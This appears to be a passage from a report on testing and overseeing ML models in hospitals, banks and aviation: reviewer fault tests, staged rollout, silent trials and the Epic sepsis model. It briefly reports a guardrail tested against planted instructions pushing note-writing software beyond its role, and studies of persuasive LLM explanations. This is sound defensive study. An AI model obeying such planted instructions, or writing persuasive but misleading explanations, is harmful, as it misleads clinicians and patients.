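In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused breathing failure in real patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

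Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that heat maps did not prevent the drop. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of old age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. To catch the fault, a clinician had to recognise what the map was highlighting, realise that it indicated age, and then distrust the prediction.

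A reviewer would have a better chance of finding the fault than these clinicians, who each saw only three biased predictions. If she sorted a few hundred of the model's predictions by age, the jump at 80 would be obvious without a heat map. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on operators to catch a fault that the reviewer missed.

Later evidence from medicine is mostly consistent with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it included (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

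### Explanations written by language models

Large language models can now write fluent explanations for an approval file, but these can be wrong, as the AI-written draft about the PREDICT heart-risk model was.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether an LLM's explanations help people judge its answers. They split 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and showed them difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

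| What readers saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 42% | 26% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also rated it helpful most often, 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided version. People caught the largest share of wrong answers with the two-sided version, but its lead of seven percentage points over no explanation could easily be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

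In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning seems to have helped readers somewhat, since they accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones. The researchers, however, describe the reasoning as persuasive but not informative. The participants also mostly could not solve the problems themselves, whereas a reviewer should know the subject.

Readers may find omissions harder to notice than errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers of flawed chains of reasoning had the most trouble detecting missing steps, and they kept trusting the model when they missed an error. Developers do not always test whether people can detect faulty explanations. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies incorrect explanations written by a language model and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether they would fool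 an operator. It suggests that a test with even ten participants would be informative.

### Where explanations have helped

The most encouraging results come from tasks where readers already know what a sensible answer looks like. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an additive model to predict hourly bike rentals but gave it too little data. Some of its curves were implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds. The 42 participants studied the curves, practised on 16 cases with feedback and then made their own predictions. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model was weak, they chose the right range 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

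All participants saw the curves, so some of the improvement may have come from common sense about cycling or from the feedback. Half could also question a chat assistant about the model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. The assistant made no measurable difference, though a study this small could have missed a moderate one.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to a reviewer's work, in which people removed concepts they thought were biasing a model. This improved the model more than removing concepts at random did, and nearly as much as automatic methods.

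Explanations can also help when the reader can check the evidence directly. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people looked at product photographs with a model's verdict and its explanation. The researchers called an explanation misleading if the person found it helpful but judged the verdict wrongly, which happened in only 3.1% of responses for their own method. The vial inspectors would be in a similar position because they can look at the vial.

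Some studies with positive results don't test whether reviewers can find faults. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so a clinician who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score.

### A planted-fault test

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by giving them a mixture of sound and faulty models. Suppose they judge 40 model files, 20 of which contain a planted fault:

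| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| **20 faulty models** | 8 | 12 |
| **20 sound models** | 2 | 18 |

The catch rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting every file, or avoid all false alarms by approving every file.

The organisation can use the two rates to estimate how much an approval lowers the chance that a model is faulty. Suppose that 10 of every 100 real models it builds are faulty. These reviewers would reject 4 of the 10 faulty models and 9 of the 90 sound ones. They would approve the other 87, of which 6 would be faulty. Their approval would therefore lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 7%.

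**Building the files.** The planted faults should resemble those the organisation fears most. A hospital might use a marker that differs between sites, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a pneumonia model that relied on such markers in chest X-rays. A bank might fill in missing incomes badly. The developers then have to confirm that the fault affects the model. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings of happy speech, and the model's AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943 because the test recordings contained coughs too. The faulty model's file would look better than the sound one's, which could mislead a reviewer.

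Apart from the planted faults, sound and faulty files should look alike, and reviewers should not know how many are faulty. Reviewers should write down the fault they think they have found. If they reject eight faulty models but identify the planted fault in only five, the other three rejections may have been lucky guesses. When a reviewer rejects a supposedly sound model, the developers should check the reason before counting it as a false alarm, because the reviewer may have found a real fault.

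**Comparing results with and without explanations.** Half the reviewers could get explanations only with files 1–20, and the other half only with files 21–40. Each set of 20 files should contain ten faulty models. Every reviewer then works both with and without explanations, and nobody sees the same file twice. The files without explanations should still include the predictions and performance results, as for the control groups that *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes.

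Suppose the catch rate is 40% without explanations and 60% with them. If the false-alarm rate also rises from 10% to 30%, the explanations may mainly have made reviewers more suspicious overall. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the explanations have probably helped reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones. An organisation could add a third condition with scrambled explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases without telling the doctors. If reviewers do as well with scrambled explanations as with real ones, they are not using the content.

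**Allowing for chance.** With 8 catches out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 32%. This is still reasonable evidence that the reviewers can tell faulty models from sound ones, because if they had rejected ten files at random, they would have included eight or more of the faulty ones only about 3% of the time.

Small tests are much worse at comparing conditions. If reviewers caught 8 of 20 faults without explanations and 12 of another 20 with them, a gap at least that large in favour of explanations would occur about 17% of the time even if explanations made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 60%, the organisation would need about 97 judgements of faulty models in each condition. Ten reviewers who each judged ten faulty files per condition would provide 100, but in practice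 the organisation would need somewhat more because several reviewers may miss the same difficult fault.

Few organisations can produce that many files for a single model. A bank can easily retrain its tree model, but the vial manufacturer may be able to produce only a few faulty networks. It could pool results across projects, or run a small test and treat it as a search for serious weaknesses. If six reviewers all miss the same fault, that is a useful finding even without statistical analysis.

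The organisation should decide in advance what results would be acceptable. If the explanations make no measurable difference, it should not present them as a safeguard in the file.

### Helping reviewers to catch more

Before opening the explanations, the reviewer should write down which inputs ought to matter, in which direction, and which ought not to matter. For the hospital's deterioration model, she might expect breathing rate and blood pressure to matter most. If an order for an urgent lactate test then appeared near the top of the list of influential inputs, it would stand out. If she saw the list first, she might think of a reason why the test belonged there.

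The evidence for this is suggestive. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula were then no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who could not. The design also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, so the early estimates may not fully explain this result. The warning about unusual apartments has better support because the researchers assigned it at random. A file could include similar warnings about cases unlike the training data.

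**Training on faults.** Reviewers need more than a tutorial on reading charts. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied had a tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Practice with known faults and immediate feedback seems more promising. But *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that training people to anticipate a language model's mistakes made them more accurate in 10 subjects and less accurate in 4. The organisation should therefore test trained reviewers on kinds of fault they have not practised.

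Reviewers need enough time to find faults, but none of the main experiments varied how long people had, so the right amount is unknown. The organisation can find out by giving some reviewers an hour per file and others a day. Extra time probably helps most if reviewers can run their own tests, such as sorting predictions by age, instead of rereading the same charts.

A second reviewer should check each model independently. If two reviewers each catch 40% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). They will also raise false alarms on 19% of sound models, so one reviewer's doubt should lead to further investigation rather than automatic rejection. The gain will be smaller if both reviewers have the same blind spots, so a data scientist and a clinician may make a better pair than two data scientists. Both should record their conclusions before conferring.

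One reader could also have the job of arguing against approval. Palod and colleagues' results give this some support, and it fits with the search for defeaters in an assurance case.

Software may be able to do part of the search. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents an automated method that looks for patterns across many explanations and describes them in words. The researchers tested it on models that had learned four planted shortcuts. It clearly identified three, described the fourth too vaguely, and raised no false alarms on models without faults. An organisation could run a tool like this on its own planted faults and compare the share it finds with the share reviewers find. Reviewers should see the tool's findings only after recording their own, or they may stop looking once the tool has found something.

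## Introducing the model in stages

An organisation can limit the damage from faults its reviewers miss by letting the model influence only a few decisions at first, and more as evidence builds up. The hospital plans to do this with version 2.4 of its deterioration model, which its developers retrained without doctors' test orders.

| Stage | New question | What the reviewer sees before the next stage | What sends the model back |
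|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Past data** | Does the model find deteriorating patients in records it has not seen? | Results by subgroup, tested explanations, known failures | It misses the agreed target, or relies on a suspicious input |
| **2. Silent trial** | Does it still work on live data? | Live results beside the earlier ones, missing inputs, warnings per ward | It finds fewer patients, inputs arrive late, or there are too many warnings |
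| **3. Advice** | Do nurses understand the warnings and notice wrong ones? | Nurses' decisions with and without the model | Nurses follow wrong warnings or ignore right ones |
| **4. Limited use** | Do patients on one ward benefit? | Time to examination, emergency transfers, deaths, effects on other work | Staff trace harm to the model, or reach patients no sooner |
| **5. Full use** | Do the benefits hold on other wards and over time? | Regular monitoring reports | The results cross a limit agreed in advance |

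At the advice stage, nurses on one ward see the warnings and decide whether to act. Under limited use, a nurse on the same ward must examine the patient within 15 minutes of a warning.

Some setbacks require repeating only one stage. If nurses misread the screen, the hospital can redesign it and repeat the advice stage. But if the developers retrain the model, the new version has to be tested on past data again, because the earlier results came from a different model.

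*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar path for models that help choose heart drugs, but adds a randomised trial before general use. The hospital could do something comparable by giving wards the model in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting.

Staged introduction suits some industries less well. A bank can run a new credit model silently beside its old scorecard, but it may wait a year or more to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A short silent trial can still show whether the inputs arrive correctly and where the two models disagree. The US exception allows urgent use before validation is complete, which makes tight limits on early use even more important.

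### What a silent trial adds

A silent trial runs the model on live cases with its outputs hidden, which tests things that past data cannot. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, these include whether inputs arrive reliably, whether outputs come in time, and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts.

Suppose 50 patients deteriorate during the hospital's three-month trial. According to the file, the model should warn of about 38 of them, but it warns of only 32. Chance could explain some of the gap, but another cause is visible in the logs. The old records listed each blood result at the time a nurse took the sample, but on the live system the result appears two hours later, when the laboratory has finished. The test on past data therefore gave the model results before anyone could have had them.

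The hospital should store an explanation with each silent output. If "no recent blood result" appears among the main reasons far more often than it did in the file, the reviewer has a clue to the delay. A silent trial is also the best time to check whether the model merely detects doctors' worries. Once nurses can see the warnings, their actions depend on the model, and it becomes much harder to tell whether staff or the model flagged a patient first.

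Hospitals have published several trials of this kind. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 heart patients at admission. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and calculated the model's accuracy each month. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an X-ray system that another British team first ran silently. The team used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare the hospital's safety case.

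The most detailed figures come from TORTUS, a company whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. TORTUS took part in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tests difficult regulatory questions on real products. Its own account is in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

TORTUS tested two safety mechanisms. One, called the Shell, removes statements that the consultation does not support. The other, the Context Guardrail, blocks typed instructions that would push the software beyond writing notes, such as a request for a diagnosis. The company tried both on simulated consultations with such instructions planted in them, and then silently on 580 real ones. It counted the notes that contained at least one unsupported statement that might affect care:

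| Mechanisms switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped in both settings. The Guardrail seems to help a little when used alone on real consultations, but the company's main analysis, of the share of affected statements in each note, found no significant effect. Real users hardly ever typed the kind of instruction the Guardrail was built to block, and only 15% typed anything extra. A reviewer who saw only the simulated results would have overestimated how much the Guardrail helps.

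A language model, not a clinician, judged which statements might affect care, so these percentages could be too high or too low. The silent run also compared different settings of software that was already in use, so it did not inform a first approval.

A silent trial should last long enough to include ordinary variation, since results from two good weeks alone can be misleading. The maker of Octopath, which examines tissue slides for signs of cancer, told an AI Airlock workshop that its model found about 91% of what it should but that its performance varied noticeably from week to week.

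Neither silent trials nor tests on past data would have exposed the asthma fault in the pneumonia model, because the fault could do harm only once doctors acted on the model's advice. The reviewer therefore still needs the explanations, and the hospital still needs to begin live use cautiously.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

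(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/*n*.

| Cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure | Time needed at 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 4 years |

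Each extra zero in the safety claim takes ten times as many cases.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test of SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions from official UK guidance. People checked 436 of its answers and found no hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, compared with 23 in 436 answers from an ordinary chatbot. SmartGuideline clearly did better, but the upper bound on its hallucination rate is still 3/436, or about 0.7%. If doctors asked it 10,000 questions a month, the test result would be consistent with up to about 70 hallucinated answers a month.

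The result also depends on what counts as a failure. An early version of SmartGuideline, which had strict safety rules, gave no usable answer to 35 of 413 questions, compared with 5 of 436 for the later version. The developers treated a missing answer as nearly harmless because it gives a doctor nothing to act on. That is reasonable for a reference tool, but if a warning system fails to produce a warning, a patient may go untreated.

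The *n* in the formula must count only cases in which the failure could have happened. If one vial in a thousand is defective, 3,000 vials contain about three defective ones, so a run without a missed crack proves very little. The cases must also be independent. A patient who stays five days gets 120 hourly scores from the hospital's model, but those scores are closer to one case than to 120. Somebody also has to check that the cases counted as clean really were clean.

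A pilot of ordinary size cannot rule out rare harms. Suppose the model contributes to one death in every 20,000 patients. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 14% chance of including such a death. To show that the rate was below 1 in 20,000, the hospital would need 60,000 patients with no such deaths, and it would still have to work out which deaths the model had contributed to. If a health service used the model for a million patients a year, the model would contribute to about 50 deaths in that time.

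The hospital can do better by looking for harm where it is most likely. Suppose the reviewer worries about a heart condition that affects one patient in 5,000. A trial of 3,000 patients would probably include none of them, but several hospitals might together find 60 in their old records. If the model handled all 60 correctly, its failure rate for this group would be below about 5%, and the condition would account for fewer than one failure per 100,000 patients. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, though explanations of the model can suggest where to look. For other dangers, the hospital has to rely on a safe fallback and on monitoring after full adoption.

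The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. Few people will mind if 1% of warnings send a nurse to a healthy patient, but a hospital could not accept a model that made 1% of its patients seriously ill. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), stakeholders preferred to judge note-writing software by the frequency and severity of its errors rather than by a single accuracy figure.

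### Giving the system more authority

Stages usually increase the number of people a model affects. A separate decision is how much the model may do without a person. EASA distinguishes four levels of AI in aviation by the relationship between the system and its user. The levels do not prescribe particular explanations, but the runway-finding system shows how the need for them would change:

| Level | What the AI does | The runway system | Who needs to understand what |
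|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user or link to a decision | Records how visible runways were on past flights | Engineers need to know how accurate the records are |
| **1** | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Outlines the runway for the pilot | The pilot needs to see what the system found and when to doubt it |
| **2** | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises | The pilot needs to know what the system will do next, in time to take over |
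| **3** | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands the aircraft itself | Certifiers need evidence about every situation the pilot used to handle; investigators need records |

At Levels 1 and 2, explanations of single outputs matter because the pilot can still act on them. At Level 3, the system has more authority and there may be nobody to read an explanation in time, so much more depends on what the certifier learned about the whole system beforehand.

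Evidence that a model works well at one level does not show that it will work well at the next. A thousand good landings by a pilot who reads the outline show little about what would happen if the system steered. An organisation should change one thing at a time. For example, the hospital could extend the warnings to ten wards before it lets the model summon the emergency team automatically.

DeepX Health, another company in the AI Airlock, examined this kind of change. Its software assesses photographs of skin for possible cancer, and a clinician may confirm the result before the patient hears it. The company asked whether a plan agreed at approval could let it remove that confirmation in steps, without a full new assessment. A workshop of regulators, clinicians and manufacturers did not settle the question. MHRA noted that removing the clinician might alter the product's risk and even its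 legal class without any change to the model. The workshop discussed imagined scenarios, not a live system, but the same concern applies to other models used under human supervision. The approval file for such a model covers the supervisor's role as well as the model, so removing the supervisor creates a new case for approval.

Some in aviation would stop at Level 1. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers and that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA takes a more gradual approach. It plans to limit how critical AI systems may be at first, and to bar them from learning while in operation. The ban on learning also keeps evidence from earlier stages valid, because a model that kept learning would no longer be the one that passed them.

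### What the AI Airlock found about explanations

Four products completed the first phase of the AI Airlock, which ended in March 2025. One was OncoFlow, which extracts facts from cancer patients' reports and matches them with treatment guidelines for the specialists who meet to discuss each case. The project set out to test whether simpler models would be easier to explain and more complex ones more accurate.

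The developers used 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 scan reports from breast cancer patients. A simple system of written rules could find dates and numbers but performed poorly on the rest, while the best language-model version extracted up to 90% of the information correctly. The rules were easier to read, but too inaccurate to be a serious alternative. For matching treatments, the developers made the language model retrieve the relevant guideline passages first, so that a clinician could compare each suggestion with its source. They also used SHAP and LIME to show which clinical facts had the most influence.

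A survey of 16 clinicians found strong demand for explanations. Three-quarters called it "extremely important" to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any. But they disagreed about how much they wanted:

- 44% wanted a full account of the data and the algorithm's logic.
- 38% preferred step-by-step reasoning.
- 19% were satisfied with a short summary.

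This is useful for designing a screen, but the survey did not test whether any of these explanations would help a clinician catch a wrong recommendation.

The work on SmartGuideline had a similar limitation. Of 19 trainee family doctors who tried it, 83% rated its answers as moderately or strongly explainable. MHRA concluded that the test had not established how much explanation clinicians need before they can trust a tool, and that the amount probably varies with their knowledge and familiarity with the patient. It also observed that hospitals already use many devices that nobody can fully explain, some in high-risk settings, so the requirement for explanation should depend on the device's risk and intended use.

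Delegates at a workshop that month, described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, thought that too much information could reduce clinicians' confidence, while too little could lead to blind trust. They favoured a short summary with more detail on request. They also heard that post-hoc methods often add another layer to interpret without showing how the model works.

The second phase produced a more promising idea. PANProfiler, which predicts tumour characteristics from tissue images, reported measurements of the tissue and tumour in the image alongside its results. A pathologist can check a measurement against the slide more easily than a coloured patch on a heat map. But a correct measurement does not prove that the model used it, so the developers would still have to test whether the explanation is faithful.

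### When a person approves every output

The advice stage becomes less safe if operators grow less careful, though many organisations treat it as safe because a person approves everything. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. An alert operator who catches 60 of the errors lets 40 through. If months of correct outputs have made the operator less careful and the catch rate falls to 10%, 90 get through. The procedure looks the same in both cases because the operator still signs every output.

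The AI Airlock found some evidence of this. In a project called FAMOS, eight readers at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow examined chest X-rays with AI suggestions. Agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all of them worked normal hours. The four in Glasgow were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning.

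MHRA read the Glasgow pattern as possible automation bias, with tiredness and inexperience as likely causes. The results were interim, and one unusual reader could account for much of the trend. Agreement can also rise because readers have correctly learned that the AI is good. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to see what readers do when the AI is wrong.

Approval may add little for other reasons too. Delegates at the 2025 workshop said that clinicians may doubt their own judgement when they override an AI. An operator may also have no independent information. For example, someone checking a draft note an hour after the consultation may not remember whether the patient mentioned an allergy. And people can approve only what the model produces. If the deterioration model fails to warn about a patient, a nurse has no output to reject, which is why the hospital's nurses keep calculating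 NEWS.

Financial regulators have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the practice and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. This could mean making a senior manager answerable for the results of a lending model, including whether the loan officers' checks work. The manager can slow the model down, pay for better checks or switch it off, whereas a loan officer who approves 200 decisions a day has little power to improve it. Accountability doesn't catch errors by itself, but it gives the manager a reason to find out whether they are being caught.

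Operators do catch obvious mistakes, so this is not an argument for removing them. The fair comparison for an automated system is the work people did before it. In the TORTUS discussions, some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee that themselves. Human approval should count in the file only for the errors that people demonstrably catch.

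EASA advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For the hospital, supervision would be real if:

- **Nurses have something to compare with the output.** They can examine the patient, and for a sample of patients they record their own judgement before they see the model's.
- **They have the time and authority to disagree.** Nobody has to justify an override more thoroughly than an acceptance.
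- **The hospital measures what they catch.** It can mix wrong warnings into regular drills that use old cases, so that no real patient is at risk. If nurses reject 12 of 20 wrong warnings in March but 4 of 20 in September, the safeguard has weakened.
- **Someone looks at many cases together.** A pattern across wards may be invisible to the nurse who sees one patient at a time.
- **The hospital can manage without the model.** Staff stay practised in the old method, and the named doctor can switch the model off at night as well as during the day.

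The last condition is easy to lose. Participants at a February 2026 workshop noted that returning to work without AI may become unrealistic once staffing and routines have adapted to it, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. They also suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback as signs of weaker checking. These signs are easy to track but ambiguous, since experienced staff may just work faster, so drills with known errors are a clearer test.

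### How the stages fail

**The pilot never ends.** A pilot on one ward spreads to six because the staff like it, and nobody asks for the review that full use would require. The model then has as much influence as an approved one, but only trial evidence behind it. The hospital can prevent this by setting an end date and a maximum number of patients at the start, and by switching the model off if nobody has made a decision by the end date. Participants at the 2026 workshop warned that small updates during a long pilot, each harmless alone, can add up to a different product, so the reviewer should compare the current version with the one that entered the pilot as well as with last month's.

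**The site is unrepresentative.** Pilots often start where staff are keen and the equipment is good. If FAMOS had covered only Leeds, it would have found no sign of growing reliance on the AI. The X-rays differed too. Glasgow's had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, and fell into four distinct groups, probably because they came from four hospitals. DeepX's workshop raised the related problem that developers often train skin cancer models on patients a clinician has already selected, whereas a pharmacy would photograph anyone who walked in. The second site should therefore be one where the model is likely to perform poorly, such as a ward with many temporary staff.

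**The criteria change after the results are known.** Suppose the hospital decided before its silent trial that the model must flag at least 70% of deteriorating patients. It flagged 32 out of 50, or 64%. A developer points out that the laboratory is slower at night, when the model flagged only 6 of 14 patients. Without the nights, it flagged 26 of 36, or 72%, and would pass.

The developer may be right about the cause. The hospital could fix the delay or limit the intended use to daytime. Either way it needs a new trial, because it chose the daytime group after seeing that the group did well, and almost any failed trial contains some group that passed.

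Repeating a trial until it succeeds has the same effect. A model that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the team can run the trial five times and report only the best attempt, the chance of reporting one with no failures rises to 22%. The reviewer should see every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

The hospital should write down the target, the patients it covers, the length of the trial and the person who decides, and give the reviewer a dated copy before the trial begins. The case of Eye2Gene, a tool for inherited eye disease, shows that a numerical target is not enough. Its developers proposed an acceptable accuracy of 70–98% for updates to its referral model, with the upper limit as a warning that the model might have fitted its data too closely. The workshop found the plan underdeveloped, mainly because it did not explain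 how anyone would make the decisions.

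## Which checks belong before use and which after

If the hospital finds a fault by testing the model on old records, the developers lose a few weeks, but a fault first found on a ward may already have harmed a patient. Old records cannot reveal every fault, so the hospital has to decide which checks must come before use and which can follow.

A check belongs before use if at least one of these conditions holds:

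- **The harm would be severe or irreversible.** A missed warning can kill a patient, while a wrongly sorted invoice can wait.
- **Someone can find the fault without live use.** Old records, drills or a silent trial may be enough.
- **The model would be hard to withdraw.** The bank could switch off its mortgage model in an afternoon, but it could not take back the 25-year loans the model had helped it make.

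A check belongs after approval if its result depends on how people and conditions respond to the model. For example, tests on old records cannot show whether nurses will still calculate NEWS properly after a year of good warnings. Some checks, including this one, belong at both stages, because careless nurses could miss a dying patient but may become careless only in live use. The hospital should do what it can beforehand, by running drills and starting on one ward, and keep checking afterwards.

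The FDA considers something similar when it decides whether a type of moderate-risk device still needs review before sale. *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) lists four factors. One is whether a change that affects safety would either be easy for users to notice before it caused harm or not materially increase the risk. The others are the device type's record of misleading claims and inherent risks, how well established the features are that make it safe and effective, and whether changes could move it into another legal class.

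| | Before use | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Write the statement and test it on borderline cases | Check who really uses the model, and for whom |
| **Data** | Check sources, gaps, labels and overlap with the test data | Check that inputs still arrive on time and mean the same thing |
| **Performance** | Test on unseen local cases, by subgroup | Compare outputs with outcomes as they become known |
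| **Explanation tests** | Test faithfulness and look for shortcuts | Track whether the main reasons change; repeat the tests after each update |
| **Operator training** | Run drills that include wrong outputs | Repeat the drills and review overrides |
| **Drift** | Choose the measures and limits, and record the starting values | Measure, and act when a result crosses a limit |
| **Incidents** | Decide who reports, who investigates and who can stop the model | Record and investigate each one, and look for patterns |
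| **Changes** | Agree which changes need a new review | Test every change, and keep the old version ready |

Drift, incidents and changes happen after approval, but the hospital has to prepare for them earlier. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, similarly advises buyers to decide how they would notice a failure and who has the authority to switch the device off.

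### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scored hospital patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which is normally easy to interpret, but it was proprietary.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their totals give these results at an alert threshold of 6:

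| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing), substantially worse than Epic had reported. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it found. There were only 183 hospital stays in which it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 alerts.

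Epic's calculations were correct, but one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. The hospital's deterioration model had the same weakness when it relied on urgent lactate tests. Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's model.

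The Michigan researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records for their test. Other hospitals could have run it during a silent trial, so by the rule above the test belonged before use.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It consists of many decision trees, which each hospital can train on its own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems while the old version ran silently beside it. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

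| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Score that catches 60% of cases** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Patients flagged who had sepsis** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, because at Michigan the model had to alert at 14 to catch the same share of cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

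In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. A model stays in use despite bad results unless somebody is responsible for acting on them.

### Monitoring a model in use

*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends monitoring three things: whether the system runs properly, whether its predictions are accurate, and whether patients benefit. The plan should fix how often to measure each one, who is responsible, and which results lead to an investigation, recalibration, a return to the previous version or withdrawal. (Recalibration adjusts the scores so that predicted risks match the observed ones.)

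Because the bank learns so late who defaults, it can watch the scores in the meantime. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share expected at approval:

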